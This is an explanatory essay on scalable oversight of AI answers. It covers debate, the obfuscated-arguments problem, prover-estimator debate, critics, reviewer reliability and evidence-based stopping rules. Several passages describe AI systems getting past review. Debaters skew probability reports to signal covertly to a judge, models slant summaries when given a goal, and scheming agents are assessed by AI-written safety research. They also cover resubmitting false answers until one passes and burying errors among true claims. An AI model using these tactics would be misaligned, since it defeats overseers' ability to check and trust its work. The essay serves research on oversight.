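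Debaters can exploit this, which is why the physics debates let each side question an earlier version of the other. That is possible with an AI system but not with a person, so for debates between people, Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, had the questions answered by a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point. This gave debaters a reason to write clear notes, since a teammate might otherwise contradict them. For the lease, somebody could open a separate conversation with the AI system for each step and ask what it means by "rent". If the replies differ, the word needs a definition before anyone judges the steps.

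Two steps of an answer can each pass review and still contradict each other. Suppose a tenant may leave on the fifth anniversary of the lease, given six months' notice and rent paid up to that day. The parties signed on 1 January 2021, but the term began on 1 April. The landlord received the notice on 1 September 2025, and the tenant has paid rent until 1 January 2026. An answer concludes that the tenant may leave, but it uses the April date to check the notice and the January date to check the rent. The reviewer of the notice step counts seven months to the anniversary and passes it. The reviewer of the rent step sees rent paid up to the anniversary and passes that. The conclusion is wrong under either date, because three months' rent is missing if April is correct and the notice was two months late if January is correct.

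Barnes and Christiano dealt with linked claims by making each answer conditional on the earlier ones. If two claims each have a 50% chance of being true but can't both be true, a debater assigns 50% to the first and then, assuming the first is true, 0% to the second. In the lease review, the person checking the rent would be told to assume that the term began in April, and would notice the missing payments. This only works if somebody knows that the date matters to both steps.

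Unlike a contradiction, a false assumption that every step shares may leave no trace in the documents. Suppose the company named as landlord in the lease sold the building last year, and the shopkeeper sent the notice, the rent and the keys to the old owner. Three reviewers each compare a document with the name on the lease, find that it matches and pass the step.

Finally, the split can leave the doubtful inference unchecked. Suppose the lease requires the tenant to give up occupation, and the AI system offers two checks: whether the lease contains this requirement, and whether the shop closed on 1 March. The answer to both is yes. Neither check covers whether a tenant who has closed the shop but left the stock in the back room has given up occupation, which is where a careful critic would start.

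### Accepting the answer's own breakdown

AI judges run into this last problem when they split an answer into the claims it makes. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked AI judges how well a reference text supported answers. On two sets of questions that needed complete answers, judges that split each answer into claims were less accurate than judges that gave one overall judgment, despite using more computation.

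On one of these sets, ASQA, judges who split the reference text instead of the answer, and checked whether the answer covered each of its claims, were 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than judges who gave one overall verdict. They used 28% to 29% more computation. Splitting the answer was competitive on questions about common misconceptions, where the main danger is a false statement, and did slightly better on 60 examples with looser standards of completeness. Completeness is essential for the lease, so the breakdown should come from a solicitor's list of requirements, not from the AI system's three reasons.

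### True statements that give a false impression

Fact-by-fact checking does poorly on the MontageLie benchmark, whose misleading texts report true events in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* measures how often a judge scores a faithful summary above a misleading one, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 50% when it checked each fact separately and 64% when it judged the whole text. Its whole-text score fell to 59% on the texts in which the fewest events had changed places. A method that also checked the order of events beat the existing fact-by-fact methods by more than 8 points.

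GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may read whole texts much better. But a better judge wouldn't fix fact-by-fact checking, because every fact it checks is true. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, similarly found that AI agents accepted unsupported conclusions from posts that were each true. The agents still did so more than half the time after majority voting or a further review of the same evidence.

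An AI system can give a slanted account without intending to deceive. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 AI model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against. The models wrote one neutral summary and another for an organisation with a goal, such as increasing enrolment in a health plan. The neutral summaries included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts, and the others included 98.5%. But when the models had a goal, they put favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones about 11 percentage points more often, and all 12 used more flattering language.

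In one example, a plan summary described a family's maximum yearly medical cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". Another line described the lack of ordinary cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net". A reviewer who asks whether the plan caps costs at $8,900 will correctly answer yes, and a reviewer who counts the facts will find all six.

Giannouris and colleagues tested whether readers would find such summaries misleading. Two people compared the 25 most distorted pairs and the 25 least distorted, without knowing which summary in each pair was written with a goal. In 28 of their 50 judgments on the most distorted pairs, they said the summary with a goal gave a better impression than the facts justified, compared with 7 of 50 for the least distorted. These pairs are the two extremes, so the results don't show how often a typical summary misleads people. Most models showed almost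 no distortion in legal scenarios, perhaps because legal writing rewards caution, so the danger is probably greater when an AI system recommends a financial product than when it explains a lease.

Debate doesn't automatically solve this problem. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a form of debate in which one AI system reports the probability of each step in a long calculation and another can challenge any report. Small inaccuracies go unpunished because the judge can't reliably tell them from accurate reports. A debater can therefore skew its reports slightly in the same direction at every step, win with the correct answer, and still use the reports to convey something else to the judge. The amount it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Their partial remedy is to have the challenger look for small deviations that persist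 over many steps, which a reviewer who sees only one step can't do.

### Sound evidence with a shared error

Bowkis and colleagues discuss a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable agent is safe to use. People or agents then combine the papers into one estimate of the probability that the new agent is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Undetected errors in this case could be very harmful.

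In one subtask, experts judge how much they can learn about the new agent from an experiment on a model organism, an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a fault. They may disagree on this, and if they misjudge it, every estimate that relies on the experiment could be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues also expect training to make the remaining errors harder to find. Developers reward agents for work that human reviewers approve, so the surviving errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

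The ten papers in Bowkis and colleagues' example might all clear the new agent by relying on one mistaken theory of how AI agents behave. Treating them as independent could then make the combined verdict overconfident, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the agent has an even chance of scheming at the outset, and each paper would clear an honest agent 90% of the time and a scheming one 30% of the time. If the papers are independent and all ten clear the agent, the odds against scheming are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a wrong theory would lead every paper to clear the agent whether or not it is scheming. The probability of scheming after ten favourable papers is then 19%. After twenty, it is 32%, because each further favourable paper makes it more likely that the theory is wrong.

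Checking pairs of papers for links can miss dependencies among larger groups. If you toss two coins and record each result and whether they match, none of the three facts tells you anything about another, but any two determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on each other in this way, and that the links may come from the agents' shared training, the reviewers' shared biases or the methods of the field. It may help to draw a network of the dependencies, as engineers do when they argue that a system is safe. Relying on a few key papers simplifies the network, but the conclusion then depends on whoever chose them.

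Asking an AI system to solve a problem again doesn't necessarily provide independent evidence. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, AI models re-solved problems without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer was compatible with the original error. The models couldn't copy the hidden answers, but they were still likely to misread the same image in the same way. Human reviewers with the same training or codebook may also make the same mistake without talking to each other.

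### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the cases so far, one person with the whole file and enough time could have found the flaw. Barnes and Christiano describe a worse case, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which they saw in debates between people about physics questions. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error, and neither side knew where the error was. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, but could only reply that each step had a small chance of being the bad one.

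A simple example in logic shows how this can happen. Someone defending a false claim *F* can pick a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, then argue that *A* is true and that if *A* is true, so is *F*. Exactly one of these two statements is false. If *A* is true, the conditional is false because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the conditional counts as true in logic because its condition isn't met. Defending each of the two statements the same way, with a new statement that is 50% likely, gives four statements. Exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false.

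Suppose a conclusion requires 1,024 statements to be true, exactly one of them is false, and a different reviewer judges each one. If the reviewers know that one statement is false but not which, each should give their own statement a credence of about 99.9%. Every statement then passes under any sensible threshold, even though the conclusion is certainly false. Multiplying the credences gives the conclusion a probability of about 37%, which is better but still far from zero. Checking 100 statements at random would find the false one only about one time in ten.

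Barnes and Christiano also give an example from arithmetic. Suppose the question is whether a very large number has any prime factors other than itself. Quick tests can show that it does without finding the factors. A dishonest debater replies that there are no factors below some number *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could always tell which could also find the factors, and that can take an impractical amount of computing.

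In this example, the judge might be persuaded that an argument about finding factors is suspicious. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, because honest arguments could be just as long and as dependent on every step. Barnes and Christiano show two partly written honest arguments, one of which already had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. The biggest disagreement over any of its final steps was roughly 100% versus 96%, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Ought's reviewers, who gave widely different credences for the same step, couldn't have made distinctions that fine.

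They concluded that an argument can be trusted only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or so robust that only many flaws would make it fail. It is unclear how often this problem would arise outside their debates. When asked whether other experts could find the errors in the physics arguments, the team said it hadn't tested this systematically.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. One AI system, the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, assigns a probability to each possible combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then chooses a subclaim to split further and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. This repeats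 for a fixed number of rounds, and then a person judges the last subclaim.

In each round, the prover earns a reward if the estimator's probability for a claim doesn't fit its probabilities for the parts of that claim and the prover correctly identifies the direction of the error. Rewards are larger in later rounds, so an honest prover who loses points because the estimator lies early on can win them back at the end, when the estimator's probability has to match a person's judgment.

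Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can treat each subclaim as equally likely to be the false one, which gives every subclaim a probability of 90% and the whole claim a probability of zero. The prover then has to pick one subclaim. That subclaim is probably true, so the 90% estimate is about 10 percentage points too low. If the prover splits it in the same way, the next error is only about one point. The prover can't gain much because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

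Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using little more computation than the prover. But some correct arguments lose too. The estimator could give low probabilities to many subclaims of a correct argument, and if the argument is fragile, the prover can't show that the conclusion still holds. An honest prover is therefore certain to have a winning strategy only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that for some number *ρ*, if each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most *ε*, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most *ρ* × *ε*.

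Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. As in Li and colleagues' debate about papers, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. In the worst case, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the errors always occur together in a group just large enough to change the result. The conclusion then fails every time, so *ρ* is 1/0.25, or 4. If a conclusion instead depends on all of 100 steps, an error rate of 1% per step could be enough to make it fail every time, so *ρ* is 100.

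The method is safest when an argument doesn't need every piece of evidence, as when a large majority of studies agree. It rejects correct but fragile arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones. It takes less work than checking everything only when *ρ* is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each split, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a saving for an argument that needs every step. In the proof, the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so splits must be small. An honest prover has to know the right answer to every subclaim, and the person at the end has to judge correctly. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

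A human review could borrow the idea that an objector doesn't need to find the flaw. A solicitor might report that the lease answer is probably wrong, even though each step looks 95% sound. The organiser could then ask the AI system for a sturdier argument instead of rejecting the objection for not naming a faulty step.

### Adding a critic

A critic who has read everything can give a reviewer the missing email or point out the two dates. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics with AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some runs, a second copy of the stronger model also stated whether it agreed and why.

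In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 percentage points. The score combined precision and recall for right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from a drop of 7 to 10 points in wrong solutions accepted as right, while false rejections hardly changed. In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to be sure that this explains the difference.

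Letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing measurable, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit for less computation. This is useful for designing human reviews, since long exchanges take up reviewers' time. But the judges in this study saw the whole problem and solution. A reviewer who sees only one step may be unable to check a critic's claim about another step and may have to take it on trust, as the judges did in the two pairings that didn't benefit.

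*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. One AI model lists specific errors that a solution might contain. Another receives the full problem, the full solution and one proposed error, and decides whether the error is real and serious enough to defeat the solution. The question is still small, but whoever answers it can see everything. For the lease, a reviewer with the whole file might be asked whether the landlord's email about the new address makes the notice invalid, which is much easier than finding the email. The method will still miss any error that the first model doesn't list.

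Making a judge look for evidence on both sides helps less. It corrected 88 of the 193 cases in which Xu's four AI judges had wrongly taken a side.

### Letting reviewers ask for more

Another option is to let reviewers request more documents or ask questions. This is worth allowing, but a reviewer has to suspect that something is missing before asking for it, and nothing about the receipt for the shopkeeper's letter would lead a reviewer to suspect that the landlord has moved. In preliminary experiments with one of their model pairings, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy.

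More conversation or research may also not make people more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions outside their expertise. GPT-4 got 75% of them right. Participants gave a probability for each option, talked to the model, then gave their probabilities again. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both options.

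Reading both arguments made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall, probably because reading the arguments for the wrong option also led some people to abandon a correct answer. GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, so each percentage point of accuracy lost on its right answers would cancel three points gained on its wrong ones. The method could still be worthwhile if false acceptances did much more harm than false rejections, as they would for the shopkeeper.

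In the second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer who checks one claim at a time online will usually find support for it, and may take that as support for the whole answer.

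Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people working with an AI model outperformed either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Perhaps they talked longer about harder questions, so the conversation may not have caused the errors. But part of the original success probably came from people knowing some answers that the model didn't and trusting it on the rest, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

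These studies show that having more information or feeling more confident is poor evidence that a reviewer is more accurate, so a review that lets people ask questions should be tested on answers known to be correct or incorrect. The participants could see the complete answer, unlike reviewers in factored evaluation, and most had no expertise in the subjects, so a solicitor might still benefit from being able to request another document.

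### A reviewer for the links and a reviewer for the whole

One reviewer can be assigned to check only how the steps connect. Barnes and Christiano added a similar check to every round of debate by asking which of the two main answers was better, given all the subquestions and their answers. An honest debater could then attack a misleading implication even if every individual statement was true. The reviewers of root claims in the film experiment had a similar task and still missed gaps, so the question alone isn't enough. Asking about something specific helps, as asking about the order of events did in the MontageLie tests.

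Comparing every pair of steps quickly becomes impractical, since four steps make six pairs but a rubric with 34 criteria makes 561. It would take less work to have each reviewer write down the dates, names and definitions they relied on, so that one person can compare the lists. For the lease, this would expose the two start dates and the two meanings of "rent". It wouldn't reveal that the building had been sold, because every reviewer would have listed the same landlord.

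To catch a shared assumption, somebody has to look beyond the file the AI system used. The best person is probably an expert who hasn't seen the answer and writes down what would have to be true for the lease to end, including who owns the building now. A reviewer who reads the whole answer can also spot a misleading order or a missing requirement, but this is slow and may not be enough if the argument is obfuscated.

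Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could show which of these remedies work. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to catch them with AI help. Researchers often test reviewers by planting errors in single statements, as Krishna and colleagues did with summaries, and a reviewer who sees only one part can find those. For the lease, the organiser could plant two incompatible start dates in different steps, or remove the email about the landlord's address, and count how often the answer still passes review.

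## How many passed checks justify accepting an answer

Passing a check is good evidence for an answer only if a wrong answer would probably have failed it. Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc turn this idea into a stopping rule in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the paper about an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. They model a person who checks such a claim one requirement at a time and sometimes makes mistakes, and calculate how many checks the claim must pass before the person accepts it.

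### Turning passes into evidence

Suppose the schedule has to meet *J* requirements. In each round the organiser draws one at random, asks the AI system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, it breaks at least one requirement, so the organiser draws a broken one with probability at least 1/*J*. A false claim therefore passes a correctly done check with a probability of at most

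*q* = 1 − 1/*J*

Clever answers can't raise this figure, because the organiser wrote the list before the conversation began and compares every answer with the records.

The organiser can still misread the records. Let *c* be the lowest probability, in any round, that the organiser does the check correctly. In the worst case every mistake lets a false claim pass, so the claim fails only if the organiser draws a broken requirement and also checks it correctly. The corrected limit on the chance of a false pass is

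1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by the inverse of the corrected limit. The organiser accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. The organiser rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, or if the evidence is still below 1/*δ* after a set number of rounds.

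Suppose *δ* = 0.05, so the evidence has to reach 20, and the organiser is right 95% of the time. With only two requirements, the corrected limit is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, so each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/0.525, or about 1.9. The evidence is 13.2 after four passes and 25.1 after five, so five passes are enough.

### What the rule guarantees

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that a false claim has at most a *δ* chance of ever reaching the threshold, however the AI system adapts its answers. They also prove that, with enough rounds to reach the threshold, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the probability that the AI system answers adequately and the probability that the person checks the answer correctly. If the AI system always answers adequately, the organiser with two requirements accepts a true claim with probability at least 0.95⁵,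 or about 0.77.

The proof for false claims is easiest to follow as a betting game, an interpretation that Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues use for this kind of evidence in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022). The organiser starts with £1 and stakes their whole balance on every check. A pass turns each £1 into £1/0.525, or about £1.90, and a failure loses everything. If the claim is false, a pass has a probability of at most 0.525, so the average return on £1 is at most £1. The organiser can't expect to make money, no matter how long they play or when they stop. If they stop on reaching £20, they can get there at most 5% of the time, because otherwise their average final balance would exceed £1. Statisticians call the general result Ville's inequality, and *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) applies it to checking election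 results.

The guarantee holds whenever the organiser stops, so they can look at the evidence after every check. But the evidence is not the probability that the claim is true, and *δ* doesn't limit the share of accepted claims that are false. Suppose an AI system makes 100 claims like the one with two requirements, and only ten are true. The organiser would accept about eight of the true ones and up to four of the 90 false ones, so a third of the accepted claims could be false.

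The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If the AI system revises the schedule after a failed check, the new version needs a new review, with its own 5% risk of accepting a false schedule. An AI system that submitted 14 false schedules could have about a 50% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### More checks, more false rejections

The next table shows the effect of a longer list or a more reliable reviewer. It keeps *δ* at 0.05 and assumes the AI system always answers adequately.

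| Requirements | Reviewer is right | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 95% | 62 | 4% |
| 20 | 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 59 | 94% |

If only one of 20 requirements conflicts with the claim, a single draw may find the conflict one time in 20, so a pass raises the evidence by 5%. The reviewer needs 62 passes to accept the claim and will make about three mistakes in the process, any of which could lead them to reject a true claim. As with any all-must-pass rule, extra checks make the reviewer less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

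The 4% is a worst case, because it assumes every mistake leads to a rejection. An organiser might misread a time and still correctly conclude that two sessions don't overlap. If half the mistakes were harmless in this way, the organiser would accept a true claim 21% of the time.

Drawing at random is a poor method for a list of 20. In 62 draws, the organiser would see about 19 different requirements, most of them several times. Going through the list once takes 20 checks, and an organiser who is right 95% of the time would then accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 36% of the time. Three people could instead check each requirement and take a majority vote, which needs 60 judgments. If they make mistakes independently, the majority is right 99.3% of the time on each requirement, and the group would accept a false claim at most 0.7% of the time and a true one at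 least 86% of the time.

Longer lists don't change this. At *δ* = 0.05, the number of passes needed is roughly 3*J*/*c*, which is always more than the *J* checks needed to go through the whole list. In an example from Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, an organiser who is right 90% of the time and has 20 rounds to check a ten-session schedule against 100 requirements would need 332 passes. If the organiser drew at random in only a fifth of the rounds and followed up suspicious entries in the rest, the number would rise to 1,663, because the rule gives no credit for choosing checks on suspicion.

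Random checks save work when a false claim has to be wrong in many places. In the debate about published papers, for example, if the claim was false, a random pick had at least a one in four chance of hitting a false report. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would need 12 passed checks to accept a claim, whether there are 100 papers or 10,000, and would accept a true claim at least 54% of the time.

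When there is too little evidence to accept a claim, reviewers can examine it further instead of rejecting it. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes audits that stop early only if there is strong evidence for the announced winner. Otherwise, the auditors continue until they have counted every ballot by hand. For the lease, the equivalent would be to send the whole file to a solicitor if the checks are inconclusive.

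### How reliable reviewers are

The guarantee requires a value of *c* that holds for every check, whatever the AI system outputs. An average success rate isn't enough, because an AI system could give accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check. Even average success rates are scarce, and they vary widely between tasks.

Nakata's *Improving Human Reliability On Checking* puts the typical rate of human error at about 1%, which would make *c* 0.99. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found much lower reliability when 125 university students judged AI solutions to school mathematics problems, nine in ten of which had a planted error. Students judged correctly 73.5% of the time when the solution was ordinary text and 85.6% when it was an interactive diagram. With two requirements, the rate for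 text would mean requiring seven passes, which guarantees a true claim at least a 12% chance of acceptance. The rate for diagrams would mean requiring six passes, which guarantees at least 39%. The students judged whole solutions of four to seven steps, so they might do better on single steps.

Doctors may miss even more errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

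A reviewer who misses many errors doesn't necessarily raise many false alarms, so it is better to measure the two rates separately. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of broken requirements and wrongly fails 2% of sound ones. With two requirements, this reviewer needs 19 passes to accept a claim and will accept a true one 68% of the time. If we used a single figure of *c* = 0.3, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim would be practically zero.

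It takes a lot of testing to justify a high value of *c*. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a standard statistical rule to calculate how many AI drafts someone must audit without finding a fault before they can stop checking. For 95% confidence that the error rate is below a given limit, the number is about three divided by that limit. By the same rule, reviewers would need 59 test checks without a mistake to justify *c* = 0.95 and 299 to justify *c* = 0.99.

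The test should also contain errors about as often as the real work does. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images had one and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who catches most planted errors in a test where half of the items are wrong may therefore be much more likely to miss the only conflict in a schedule. In one of Lijo's experiments, an AI judge that was told errors were ten times rarer in the drafts than they really were checked fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

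When nearly every answer on a checklist is yes, Nakata suggests asking for something the reviewer can't guess. On the form, the organiser could ask for the start and end times of two sessions instead of whether they overlap.

### When small checks beat one large check

Splitting a review into small checks makes each one easier, but it also divides the reviewer's time between them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc represent this with a simple model of reliability:

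*c* = *f* × *e*^(−*ℓ*/*r*)

Here *f* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the reviewer's effort and expertise. The *cognitive load* *ℓ* is how much the reviewer has to read and keep in mind, and *r* is larger for experts, who cope better with a heavy load. If total effort is fixed, each additional check leaves less effort for the others, so *f* can only fall or stay the same. Small checks can be more reliable only if they reduce the load enough to make up for any drop in *f*.

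Longer reviews reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, so only some lengths meet both targets. In one of their examples, a correctly done check passes a false claim 20% of the time, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per round. To keep false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%, the reviewer must do between two and 11 checks. If *q* is too high or *c* too low, no length works.

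They use matrix multiplication to compare small checks with a single large one. An AI system claims that multiplying two 20-by-20 grids of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third grid, *C*. The reviewer could do the whole multiplication with a calculating tool and compare the results. Or they could pick a random list *t* of 20 zeros and ones, multiply *B* by *t* and then *A* by the result, and see whether this equals *C* times *t*. If *C* has a wrong entry, at least half of the possible lists expose the error, because there is a position in the list where at least one of 0 and 1 exposes it, whatever the other entries are. So *q* is ½, and the reviewer can repeat the test with new lists.

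| Method | False claim accepted at most | True claim accepted at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The targets were to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, and only the set of five random tests meets both. Four tests would accept too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones.

This result depends on loads that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc chose for illustration. They gave the full multiplication a load of 0.20 and the five tests a total of 0.06, although the tests need three quarters as much arithmetic. With a load of 0.10, the full multiplication would also meet both targets, accepting a false claim at most 3.4% of the time and a true one at least 96.6% of the time. The example shows that small checks can outperform a full one, but only measurements of real reviewers could show whether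 they do so in practice.

Fatigue is also hard to measure. In the model, it mainly limits how many rounds a person can do. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports that people answering questions about AI reasoning worked faster as the session went on, with no significant change in accuracy. But they were right only 29% of the time, so fatigue could not have lowered their accuracy much.

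### Checks with no known failure rate

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc ran simulations without human participants, in which an AI judge questioned a second model about its answer and then accepted or rejected it. The judge didn't draw checks at random or add up evidence, so the simulations don't test the theorems. They do show that surviving questioning can be weak evidence that an answer is right. In runs from the team's earlier *Trust but Verify* (2026), the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 198 difficult science questions, it accepted 67% of the right first answers without any change and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. On the same harder questions, a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones when GPT-5.5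 gave the answers.

A proposed test of the method on people would compare three groups with the same claims, tools and total time. The first group would review the whole claim at once, the second would do small checks with the evidence already laid out, and the third would do small checks and ask the AI system for evidence. Comparing the first two groups would show whether splitting the review helps, and comparing the last two would show whether talking to the AI system adds anything.

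A more basic problem is that *q* is usually unknown for arguments in ordinary prose. The organiser can calculate it because the list of requirements is complete and a conflict has to break at least one. A reviewer judging whether a quote supports a claim about a film has no such list. In some of Ought's trees, a false claim was likely given the quotes, and only the rest of the review showed that it was wrong. A careful reviewer would pass such a step every time, so *q* is 1 and even a thousand passes would add no evidence.

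One could estimate *q* by giving reviewers false arguments and counting how many pass. But the estimate would hold only for arguments like those in the test, and an AI system might produce more persuasive ones. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) describes a method that compares an AI judge's scores with those from a pool of reference tasks to decide when the evidence is strong enough to release an answer. This method doesn't require an estimate of *q*, but it has a similar limitation because the reference tasks have to resemble the new ones.

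### Sampling sentences instead

A reviewer can also check a random sample of an answer's sentences. *LongEval* showed, using summaries, that a sample is good enough for estimating an average, but a sample can easily miss one fatal error.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how often an answer that passes a sample check is free of errors. It assumes that a perfect checker tests five claims per answer, and that half of all answers are free of errors while the rest contain two false claims each. If the answers have ten claims, 61% pass, and 82% of those that pass are free of errors. If they have 80 claims, 94% pass, but only 53% of those are free of errors. That is barely above the initial 50%, because the sample misses both false claims in 88% of the flawed answers. Simulated reviews of claims from two fact-checking datasets gave nearly the same figures.

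An AI system could therefore make its mistakes harder to find by surrounding them with true statements. To be 90% sure that an answer that passes has no errors, the reviewer would have to check seven claims if the answer has ten, or 53 if it has 80.
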